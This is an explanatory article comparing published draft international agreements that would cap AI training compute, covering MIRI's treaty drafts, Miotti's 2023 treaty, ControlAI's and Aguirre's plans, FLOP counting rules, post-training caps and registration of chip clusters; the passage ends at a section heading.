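# How draft international AI agreements would restrict training runs and require reporting

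## The published drafts and what they are meant to do

Since 2023, several researchers and campaign groups have published draft treaties and policy plans that would limit the computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Most were written out of concern about artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task and that its makers may be unable to control. The proposed methods come from arms control. States would accept a limit, declare the equipment that could be used to exceed it, admit inspectors and face some penalty for cheating. No government has adopted any of these texts. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose staff acknowledge that they are not policymakers and describe most of their numbers as best guesses.

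### What training is and how to count it

Today's AI models consist mostly of billions or trillions of numbers called parameters, and training is the computation that adjusts these numbers until the model does well at its tasks. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. Post-training then fits the model for particular uses, for example by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference, which also takes computation but does not change the parameters.

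MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. It uses "post-training" more broadly than engineers do, to include any further training of a model that existed before the treaty took force. The draft sets a tighter limit on post-training than on new training, and the broad definition is presumably meant to stop developers from taking a large existing model and training it further, up to the full limit for new training.

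The unit of counting is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication in the format that computers use for numbers with a fractional part. A total in FLOP measures how much work a run did. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works. The two differ as distance differs from speed, and a simple product connects them:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)

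Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. MIRI measures speed in H100-equivalents, named after an NVIDIA chip sold for AI work. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Running 1,000 such chips for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation would use about 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the cap in MIRI's draft. A hundred chips would reach the same total in 300 days. A limit on total FLOP therefore does not by itself determine which buildings to monitor, so several proposals also regulate clusters by their speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals, treats the two kinds of limit separately for this reason.

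The drafts do not all count FLOP the same way. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, which leaves unclear how a developer should declare a run done in 16-bit arithmetic. MIRI's definition uses the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot halve the declared total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

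### Why computation is the thing to limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's full report, aims to limit dangerous ability, but nobody can measure the ability of a model that does not exist yet. The report argues that the field cannot reliably predict when systems will become dangerous, and that nobody knows what scale of training would make them so. Regulators cannot simply train a model and then test it, because if a finished model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to police inference as well as training, which is far more invasive.

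Developers can estimate how much computation a training run will use because they have to arrange the chips and time in advance. MIRI's annotated draft calls for this estimate before training begins. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. It therefore presumes that any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors have to show how much computation was used, but need not prove the developer's intent or the AI's ability.

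A further, practical reason is that chips are easier to find than software. MIRI's *Summary* of the report points out that NVIDIA designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Koopmanschap and Barten add that just three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. A treaty can put inspectors in a handful of factories, but it can't have them check every laptop that holds a copy of some code.

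Still, computation is an imperfect proxy for a model's ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as training methods improve. If that trend held, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach today would take 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. In MIRI's draft, 10²⁴ FLOP is the cap on training, and nobody has to report anything below 10²² FLOP. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap set below current practice still would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models that fit under it.

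The drafts respond differently to improvements in training methods, which let developers build more capable AI without crossing a compute threshold. Miotti calls his own thresholds imperfect proxies and has the parties review them every year. MIRI wants to prevent the improvements by restricting research on training methods, though it concedes that this is normally a bad idea. Its plan still assumes that better AI will continue to need large training runs. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the plan, acknowledge early signs that this is changing, beginning with OpenAI's o-series models, which gain ability by computing for longer when they answer. They think their agreement would suffice if states adopted it soon, but expect to become less confident the longer states wait. This judgement can't be checked against experience because no such regime has been tried.

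### Treaty texts and policy plans

The Miotti draft and MIRI's two versions contain articles that states could in principle sign. The other documents compared here are policy plans and proposals, some detailed enough to include numbers.

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote the 2023 draft treaty, whose fourteen articles are modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. (Finke credits it to Miotti and Akash Wasil, but the text carries only Miotti's name.) States would ban any system above a "Moratorium Threshold" and regulate those between it and a lower "Danger Threshold". They would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence outright, however much computation they used, though the draft gives no test for whether a system has reached either level. Parties promise to report where their large stocks of chips are, but they agree only to negotiate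 in good faith to create the international agency that would verify this. The treaty would enter into force sixty days after the second ratification. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from October of that year, proposes that the United States and the United Kingdom adopt national caps at once, and that the first country with a cap then draft the treaty.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, also puts national law before a treaty. Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024), two of them posting under forum names, announced its plan, *A Narrow Path*, on 7 October 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten work from the April 2025 edition. In the first of the plan's three phases, countries pass laws and set up institutions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. In the second, they set up international bodies to stop geopolitical rivalry from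 undoing the first. The third phase is for developing the science that would let people build powerful AI and keep control of it. ControlAI's accompanying campaign, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, asks citizens to lobby their own lawmakers first and treats a treaty as the result of enough countries having acted.

*A Narrow Path* bans the largest training runs and sets up a licensing system for runs below that limit. ControlAI's undated brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, describes a licensing system with no limit on computation. A developer planning a large run applies for a training licence and submits plans for reducing its risks, including how to shut the system down. Owners of big data centres need a compute licence and must know who their customers are. Anyone who builds on a licensed model needs an application licence, which is granted automatically if the new product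 adds no significant ability. Unlike MIRI's drafts, this scheme could let a large company train at any scale, as long as it met the licensing requirements and its model had none of the abilities on a prohibited list.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay dated 5 March 2025 that replaced a 2023 version, objects instead to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He accepts powerful AI that lacks one of the three, which he calls Tool AI. He proposes a public accounting of computation, hard caps, strict liability for developers of systems that combine all three, and regulation in tiers according to risk. International agreements would come later, as the long-term framework for these measures. Unlike MIRI, he would cap the running of models as well as their training, because he considers a system that operates fast enough dangerous in itself.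 He would also count computation from further back than MIRI would. The tally on the Keep the Future Human website works back from a model's output and counts every computation that could have affected it, including the preparation of the data and the work of any earlier AI that produced that data, until it reaches a point where a person changed the input significantly. MIRI's definition of a training run depends on whether parameters change, so it does not obviously cover text that one model writes for another to learn from.

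Also in March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals published since 2023 in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and ended with one of their own, a "conditional AI safety treaty". It too has a computation threshold, but crossing it brings a developer under international oversight rather than breaking the treaty. The treaty requires a stop only if the risks turn out to be unacceptable. This is much easier for a government to accept than a halt, but it depends almost entirely on somebody being able to judge a model's danger in time, which MIRI's authors say nobody can do.

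The Compute Pause Button, which Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed in June 2025, is mainly about enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists its parts as caps in FLOP, registries of chips, and offline licensing, in which a chip's built-in software stops it from working without a current permit. The survey's objection to international proposals of this kind is that they rely on devices that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. This objection applies more to the Pause Button than to MIRI's draft, in which human inspectors start with physical access to the chips and, as a fallback, any machine that nobody can verify is switched off.

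### MIRI's two versions

MIRI staff were presenting a treaty proposal in public by August 2025. That month, Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) called for an international body, a ban on large-scale training and restrictions on research. The annotated draft, which pairs each article with a commentary and historical precedents, is a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The report followed in November 2025, with the full agreement in one appendix and others on first steps, a staged route to the agreement and how to find existing chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version on 15 July 2026 without the appendices, so the articles themselves are only in the longer report.

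The annotated draft and the report set the same training limits and the same size at which a cluster of chips comes under supervision, but their political arrangements differ considerably. The annotated draft describes a United Nations-style treaty with a conference of all parties, a fifteen-member council and decisions by majority. The report describes a deal between the United States and China, which other countries join later and in which those two decide by consensus. This difference also affects how training runs are approved. Under the annotated draft, a run is approved if the agency does not answer the developer's state within thirty days, unless the agency has asked for more time. Under the report's version, according to MIRI's summary, inspectors from both the United States and China must approve each run on site.

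The later draft also narrows the research ban. The earlier draft restricted any improvement to frontier AI methods that would make the models more capable or efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The later draft restricts methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose systems or dramatically cut the computation they need. It expressly permits narrow work such as medical diagnosis and leaves other kinds of AI for a possible later extension.

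Scher and colleagues focus on the United States and China because they expect other countries to take longer to catch up. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would draw level in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years. The two governments can therefore start a halt, but they need the rest of the world to sustain it. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese pressure to bring most other states in, though one could doubt this. A council of only two countries can act quickly, but every other government would have to accept inspections under rules it cannot vote on.

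### How long the restrictions would last

MIRI wants a halt that could last decades. Its suggested conditions for lifting the halt include a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) with years of demonstrated success, wide agreement that the field's methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. MIRI grants that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but says nobody can know in advance whether five years would be enough. A short agreement may expire before the problem is solved, while one designed for a long halt can still be ended early. MIRI also lists drawbacks of the halt, including useful AI that would go unbuilt, the loss of the American lead, losses to industry and financial markets, possible leaks of secrets through inspections, and some opportunities for authoritarian governments.

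Miotti's treaty sets a vaguer condition for ending its moratorium. Its future agency may lift the ban once it has compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. *A Narrow Path* uses a twenty-year period. Finke reads Aguirre's 2023 version as arguing that some levels of AI should never exist, which would imply no exit clause. Aguirre's 2025 text is a little softer, saying that humanity may one day choose, deliberately and together, to build more powerful systems.

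Finke looked at how comparable treaties end, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Montreal Protocol, and found that none names a state of the world in which the whole agreement lapses. They mostly set rules for a single member's withdrawal. He recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This is sensible because no one can write those conditions today, but it leaves the hardest question to an organisation that does not yet exist. A company that expects the period to expire could also spend it stockpiling for afterwards.

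### Where governments stand

Governments' commitments so far fall far short of a cap. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, by ControlAI's account, 28 governments agreed to intervene in AI development that poses severe risks, and a second summit in 2024 produced a commitment to build up national AI safety institutes. Companies' promises to restrict development in cases of unacceptable risk remained voluntary. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they still wrote in their July 2026 abstract that the political will is missing. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* placed international proposals for governing computation at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. There is some public pressure. Scher and colleagues mention a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called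 for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. MIRI does not expect states to adopt its agreement right away. It sketches a route that starts with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs, and only then negotiations over a limit.

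## How much training each draft allows

Published proposals for a limit on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI's draft would forbid any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, while Aguirre would allow runs of up to 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, and 100,000 would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in nearly ten months.

Most drafts pair the cap with a lower threshold, above which a developer must report the run, get a licence or accept monitoring. The last column of the table shows how each draft would apply to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues estimate that its training used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

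| Draft | Bans runs above | Lower threshold | Duty between the two | DeepSeek-V3's training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, for MIRI | 10²⁴ (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² | Advance report, approval, monitoring | Banned |
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10²⁴, in 32-bit operations | 10²¹ | National rules and safeguards | Banned, unless low-precision operations count for less |
| Compute Pause Button, from Koopmanschap and Barten | 10²⁵ | None listed | None listed | Allowed |
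| *A Narrow Path*, from Koopmanschap and Barten | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence | Allowed without a licence |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Report to a regulator | Allowed; a report only if its inputs add enough |

Koopmanschap also co-wrote the Compute Pause Button, so a mistake about its cap is unlikely. ControlAI's brief on national regulators partly supports the figures for *A Narrow Path*. It has the same 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for a training licence but no cap at 10²⁷. Both of Aguirre's numbers match his essay, but Koopmanschap and Barten describe his lower threshold as a licensing regime. In the essay, a developer who crosses 10²⁵ FLOP only has to report the total, and licences depend on how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is.

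The table omits ControlAI's brief and the conditional AI safety treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* because neither bans a run for its size alone. Existing law also sets computation thresholds without banning runs above them. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk, and it imposes extra duties on them. MIRI's ban would begin at a tenth of that threshold. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* mentions a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, that required developers to register models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

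### What counts towards the total

Two developers could do the same work but declare different totals if they followed different counting rules. Developers often train many trial versions of a model with different settings and keep the best one. MIRI's definition of a training run includes large searches like this if they update parameters. *Keep the Future Human* leaves out trials that a person has reviewed and discarded. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions at 10²³ FLOP each, reviews them and keeps one. Under MIRI's rule, the whole search could count as one run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and exceed the cap. *Keep the Future Human* would count only the 10²³ FLOP used to train the version the developer kept.

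Aguirre is stricter about counting the training of earlier models. He would count a fine-tuned model's total as the original model's training plus the fine-tuning. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation, the small model's total would include the larger one's training. Suppose a small model needs 5 × 10²³ FLOP of its own and is trained on the outputs of a model that took 2 × 10²⁵. MIRI would count 5 × 10²³, which is below the cap but needs approval. Aguirre would count 2.05 × 10²⁵, about forty times as much, and require the developer to report it, but his cap is high enough to permit the model.

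Aguirre's rule makes sense because distillation can pass on abilities with much less computation than it took to create them. But the rule would be hard to apply, since much of the text on the web now comes from AI systems, and a developer who collects it cannot tell which model wrote each page or how much computation went into that model. Aguirre would start with documented good-faith estimates every quarter and only later require cryptographic proof. Even that proof could only cover computations that somebody recorded at the time.

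His cap is also ambiguous. The essay's main text applies the 10²⁷ FLOP limit to all the computation behind any output, including the training of every model that contributed to it, but the appendixes apply it to the training of a single model. Two models trained with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP each would both be legal under the appendixes' version. An answer they produced together would break the main text's limit, because it would have 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP behind it.

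A run's total under MIRI's draft also depends on the precision of its arithmetic, because the rule takes the higher of the raw number of operations and the 16-bit equivalent. The draft doesn't define the equivalent, but its formula for chip speed multiplies operations by the number of bits, so a 32-bit operation probably counts as two 16-bit operations and an 8-bit operation as half of one. A run of 6 × 10²³ 32-bit operations would then count as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and exceed the cap. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations would also exceed it, because the rule would use the raw total, which is twice the 16-bit equivalent.

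Miotti's treaty counts 32-bit operations and has no second total. If it weighted formats in the same way, its cap of 10²⁴ would permit 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 16-bit arithmetic or 4 × 10²⁴ in 8-bit. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, done entirely in 8-bit arithmetic, would count as 7.5 × 10²³ and be legal. So the cap, though nominally the same as MIRI's, could allow up to four times as much computation. The treaty's definitions also don't specify what a training run is, so it is unclear whether later fine-tuning adds to a model's total.

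### Existing models and the current frontier

Miotti's treaty would prohibit possessing and using systems above its cap, as well as developing them. Scher and colleagues report that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights (the parameters) of many of these models, so to enforce Miotti's treaty governments would have to stop people from keeping copies on their own machines. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models because MIRI thinks it infeasible to stop them. It bans only new training of that size, so people who already have DeepSeek-V3, for example, could keep it, but nobody could train it again.

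MIRI's full report places the cap slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. Besides DeepSeek-V3, it lists DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* places the cap far below today's frontier models. The two descriptions can both be true because the three listed models came close to the frontier in ability without being the largest of their time.

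Nobody outside the leading companies can say exactly how far above 10²⁴ FLOP the frontier now is. Scher and colleagues note that developers publish so little that only some models have confident estimates. They cite 2024 work by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán, which found that the computation used in frontier training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that 10²⁷ FLOP was more than any existing system had used. If growth continued at the rate Sevilla and Roldán found, the largest runs would be 9 to 13 times bigger by October 2026 than when Aguirre wrote, and a developer then at about 10²⁶ FLOP would now be at his proposed cap. Growth may have been slower, but a cap chosen to exceed the training computation of every existing model may no longer do so.

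### Why the caps lie so far apart

Scher and colleagues argue for a low cap because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they think a cap set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. They also allow for the delay between drafting an agreement and its taking force. Training methods will probably improve in that time, so a model trained at the cap will then be more capable, potentially much more, than one trained at the cap today.

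Aguirre intends his cap for a different purpose, as a backstop against superintelligence. He doubts that a limit on computation would prevent human-level AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption, unless the limit were quite low, so he relies on liability and safety regulation for that danger. He doesn't claim that everything below 10²⁷ FLOP is safe, and even his exemption from strict liability for small models would apply only below a threshold at least ten times lower than the cap. He adds that a higher or lower cap might prove justified as people learn how ability grows with computation.

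The high cap is also easier to adopt. When Aguirre proposed it, no finished model exceeded it, so a company that accepted it would give up only planned models. MIRI's cap would immediately rule out new training on a scale that dozens of existing models had already reached. MIRI defends this with precedents from arms control. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. MIRI also cites a closer match, the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That treaty restricted the development of new weapons and left existing ones alone, much as MIRI's cap would leave existing models in use.

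MIRI's staff believe that today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns them. If they are right, a somewhat higher cap would also have been safe with the methods used so far, and the difference is a deliberate buffer. If models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP are still safe, a cap of 10²⁴ leaves a hundredfold buffer, which threefold yearly progress in training methods would use up in about 4.2 years. A cap of 10²⁷ would leave no buffer, because it would permit runs ten times larger than those assumed to be safe. The low cap makes sense for someone who expects to spend years negotiating and then decades in a halt, but it is very restrictive at the start for someone who wants a legal limit this year and expects to rely mainly on other rules.

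### How quickly a fixed cap loses its effect

The standard objection to all these fixed thresholds is that they become outdated. *Beyond the Threshold*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this will always happen. Its example is the EU's 10²⁵ line, which a model might stay under by using a more efficient design or by computing for longer when it answers.

The size of the problem depends on how fast training methods improve. If they become g times as efficient each year, then after t years a run at a fixed cap C achieves what would have taken

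C × gᵗ

If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a training run at a fixed cap of C FLOP can, after t years, match one that would have needed C × gᵗ FLOP at the start. Scher and colleagues use g = 3, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. At that rate the cap becomes ten times looser in 2.1 years and a thousand times looser in 6.3, so after about six years MIRI's cap would be as loose as Aguirre's was at the start. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers described their cap as slightly below DeepSeek-V3. One year of threefold progress is enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to match that model.

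Aguirre cites a slower rate, a factor of 2.5 a year, from research on image recognition. At that rate, the thousandfold gap closes in 7.5 years instead of 6.3, so the choice between the two estimates matters little. Both describe progress before the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, and the rate may have changed since. If it were now tenfold a year, the gap would close in three years, and a government that took two years to ratify a treaty would lose most of the buffer before the treaty took effect.

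Averages also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another advance of that size would let a run at MIRI's cap achieve what now takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than any of the three near-frontier models MIRI names used in training. Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about steady progress because they might come with little warning.

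A cap would still slow progress. If training computation grows four- to fivefold a year and developers use it three times as efficiently each year, the combined gain is twelve- to fifteenfold a year. A cap stops the growth in computation but leaves the threefold efficiency gain, so an advance that used to take one year would take about two and a quarter to two and a half. A cap below the frontier also sets developers back at the start. With a frontier at 10²⁶ FLOP and a cap at 10²⁴, efficiency gains would take 4.2 years to make up the difference. These figures assume that the cap does not affect research on efficiency. It might slow that research, since developers learn a good deal from their largest runs, or speed it up, since efficiency would be the main thing left to compete on.

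A cap that slows progress by half may be worth having, but it isn't the long halt that MIRI wants. The drafts try to prevent the decay in two ways. The first is to keep lowering the cap. Miotti's treaty notes that dangerous systems will need less computation over time, partly because of new prompting techniques, which involve no training. Keep the Future Human would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the reviewers would have to cut the cap to a third every year to hold ability constant. If Miotti's treaty had taken force in 2023 and three yearly reviews had followed this rule, the cap would now be about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100 H100 chips can do that in eleven days. A cap this low would apply to many more organisations, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement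 to become harder and more expensive as the cap falls.

The second way is to slow the improvement in methods by restricting research, as MIRI's draft does. The restriction could be useful even if it worked imperfectly. If it reduced yearly gains from threefold to 1.5-fold, the cap would take 5.7 years instead of 2.1 to become ten times looser. But it is uncertain whether a research ban could achieve even this, and if it failed, MIRI's low cap would only have delayed the problem. The objection is therefore strongest against plans with a high cap and no restriction on research.

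Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, the most anyone could own without monitoring, would take about a week to reach MIRI's lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, and they conclude that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. A week is right if the chips run 16-bit arithmetic at full speed. At 40 per cent utilisation it would take 18 days, which slightly strengthens their conclusion. They report that models trained at this scale with current methods have so far appeared innocuous. Threefold progress would also change what such models can do, and MIRI wants to monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP partly to notice such changes.

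### The separate cap on post-training

MIRI's draft is the only one with a separate numerical cap on post-training, which it sets at 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues intend it for models that existed before the agreement. Because the cap is the same for every model, it allows a smaller share of the original training compute for larger models, about 3 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.1 per cent for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

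The post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP would almost certainly forbid reinforcement learning on the scale that has produced the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through long problems. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, by further training V3. MIRI's figures are about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and 3 × 10²⁴ for V3, so the difference is around 10²⁴, ten times the cap. Both figures are rounded and the real difference could be a good deal smaller, but it would be under 10²³ only if rounding accounted for nearly all of the gap. A cluster of 1,000 H100s performs 10²³ FLOP in three days, and the leading developers have far larger clusters. MIRI intends the cap to restrict old models in this way.

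The post-training cap works less well for new models. The commentary ties it to older models, but the article itself prohibits any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Suppose a developer pre-trains a new model with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, then uses the same amount for reinforcement learning. The total is 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of the main cap, but the second stage would be illegal. Another developer could, with approval, legally use 9 × 10²³ FLOP for pre-training alone. It is hard to see why the first model would be more dangerous.

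A developer could try to escape this by doing the reinforcement learning earlier. MIRI's definition of pre-training includes reinforcement learning if it comes before the model's adaptation to a particular task or domain. Training on mathematics problems could count as adaptation to a domain, with a limit of 10²³ FLOP, or as teaching general reasoning, with a limit of 10²⁴. Another dispute could arise over which computation to count. Reinforcement learning alternates between inference, in which the model produces many attempted answers, and adjusting the parameters according to how good those answers were. MIRI's definition covers any computational process that optimises parameters. The sensible reading includes the attempts, but a developer who counted only the adjustments could declare a much smaller total.

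The draft also has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs. Under its definitions and its article on training, ten rounds of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model could count as ten legal runs or one illegal run. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later rounds, since each is above the reporting threshold. But developers would not have to report a hundred rounds of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which each fall below that threshold and together come to 9 × 10²³. A series of rounds on one model could arguably count as a single process, and MIRI leaves many details to later annexes. However, a rule for adding up runs probably belongs in the main text, because developers routinely stop and restart runs.

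Other plans avoid some of these problems. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable, without setting a FLOP threshold. This would cover small changes that are effective, but someone would have to measure the gain, and the developer would have to predict it before starting. Aguirre would count all further training towards the model's total compute, so a developer couldn't avoid his cap by splitting the training into rounds. However, the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is too high to restrain further training. A developer could give DeepSeek-V3 more than 300 times its original training compute before reaching it.

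MIRI could adopt his counting method and keep its own numbers. Each new model would be limited to 10²⁴ FLOP of total training, by any method. Each older model would be limited to a total of 10²³ FLOP of further training from the day the agreement took effect.

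## Which computing clusters must be registered

To enforce a cap on training, an authority must know the location of any chips that could be used to exceed it. MIRI's draft requires states to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. ControlAI would require a licence from roughly 100 H100s, and Aguirre would begin strict checks at roughly 1,000. MIRI's threshold is by far the lowest, but its training cap is also much lower. An unregistered cluster at MIRI's threshold could reach MIRI's cap in about two years, while a cluster at ControlAI's threshold would need about three centuries to reach the cap in *A Narrow Path*.

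### What counts as a cluster

Scher and colleagues define a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents, or 15,840 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a location, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on a task together. Two eight-chip H100 servers total exactly 16 H100-equivalents, so they are not covered, but three in one building are, even if they are not connected to each other.

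MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, so people with graphics cards don't form a cluster just by being online. The condition about working together has no minimum speed, so it would apply to chips in different cities that train one model over ordinary connections. That condition is hard to check. An inspector can measure the capacity of a cable, but if distant owners share a training run, an inspector at either site may see only a few busy chips.

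The definition of an AI chip is broad too. AI chips are not sharply distinct from other processors, so MIRI's draft would count any processor that its owner could configure to train or run AI. It leaves a more precise definition to an annex. A film studio with a few hundred graphics cards for rendering might have to register them, even if it has never trained a model. The draft's formula for chip speed gives an H100 the same score for 8-bit and 16-bit operations, although the chip does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second.

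### What a state has to declare

Under Article V, each state has 120 days after the agreement takes effect to locate its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and send a register to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's international authority. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States must update it at least every 90 days.

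On MIRI's assumptions about chip performance, 130 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the 90 days between updates. The draft therefore requires states to report chip movements separately. A state must give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, at home or across a border. The Technical Body must approve the transfer first, and inspectors may watch it. For an international shipment, both states agree on the route and the custody of the chips with the Technical Body. In an emergency, a state may move chips at once and report the transfer as soon as practicable.

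The notice rule has no minimum size, so read literally, it covers the sale of a single graphics card. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues describe monitoring sales above one H100-equivalent. The transfer rule needs a similar minimum, or the Technical Body will have to approve gamers' purchases of graphics cards.

Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip stays on the register and counts as functional until the Technical Body has certified its destruction. Nobody may salvage or resell its parts without permission. Without these rules, an owner could report working chips as faulty, or repair broken ones later, and use them to build an unregistered cluster.

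Arms control has precedents for such a register. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty exchanged inventories of their capital ships, and under the START I treaty the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic arms. Computers are much easier to move than those weapons were. A van can carry enough servers to exceed MIRI's threshold, so the draft needs serial numbers and rules on transfers as well as a list of sites.

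The 120-day deadline conflicts with MIRI's own timetable for finding the chips. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues have authorities monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They expect owners to have reported clusters of 16 to 100 chips by day 100 too, but they allow two years to track those clusters down. Article V requires states to have located and moved every covered cluster by day 120, so a state that followed the appendix could be in breach for more than a year and a half.

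The commentary on Article V mentions tiered deadlines as an alternative, with the largest clusters registered first, but raises the concern that this would give states more opportunity to hide chips. Tiers still look better than a deadline that even honest states would miss, because inspectors could not then tell from a late register which states were cheating.

### Moving small clusters into declared sites

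Most of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of where chips are, but only MIRI's would gather the chips into monitored facilities. Owners would keep ownership of their chips and could still use them for permitted work. A large data centre could usually stay where it is, under private ownership, if it accepts monitoring. MIRI's appendix applies this rule to sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents that can meet the security requirements. It would move clusters of fewer than 1,000, and has no general rule for the sizes in between.

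A university department with three eight-chip servers would therefore have to house them in a monitored data centre elsewhere and use them remotely. Governments could make this easier to accept by buying the chips or subsidising the electricity at the new site. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could also use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. They acknowledge that some declared sites may first need more space, which could make the 120-day deadline even harder to meet.

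States also have to keep the number of sites small enough to monitor, and the Technical Body can order them to consolidate further. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Under the draft, states should also avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers, because mixed sites are harder to check. This rule is more tentative, since many data centres already mix the two and separating them might take more effort than it saved.

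Consolidated chips are easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement and tries to build superintelligence before others can stop it. But MIRI mainly wants to consolidate chips because it sees no other feasible way to monitor them today, short of destroying them. If chips had secure built-in mechanisms for remote checks, they could stay where they were. Scher and colleagues, citing 2024 estimates by Aarne and colleagues, think such mechanisms need another two to five years of development. Retrofitting existing chips might take one or two years after that, if somebody has already tracked them.

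### Keeping new chips on the register

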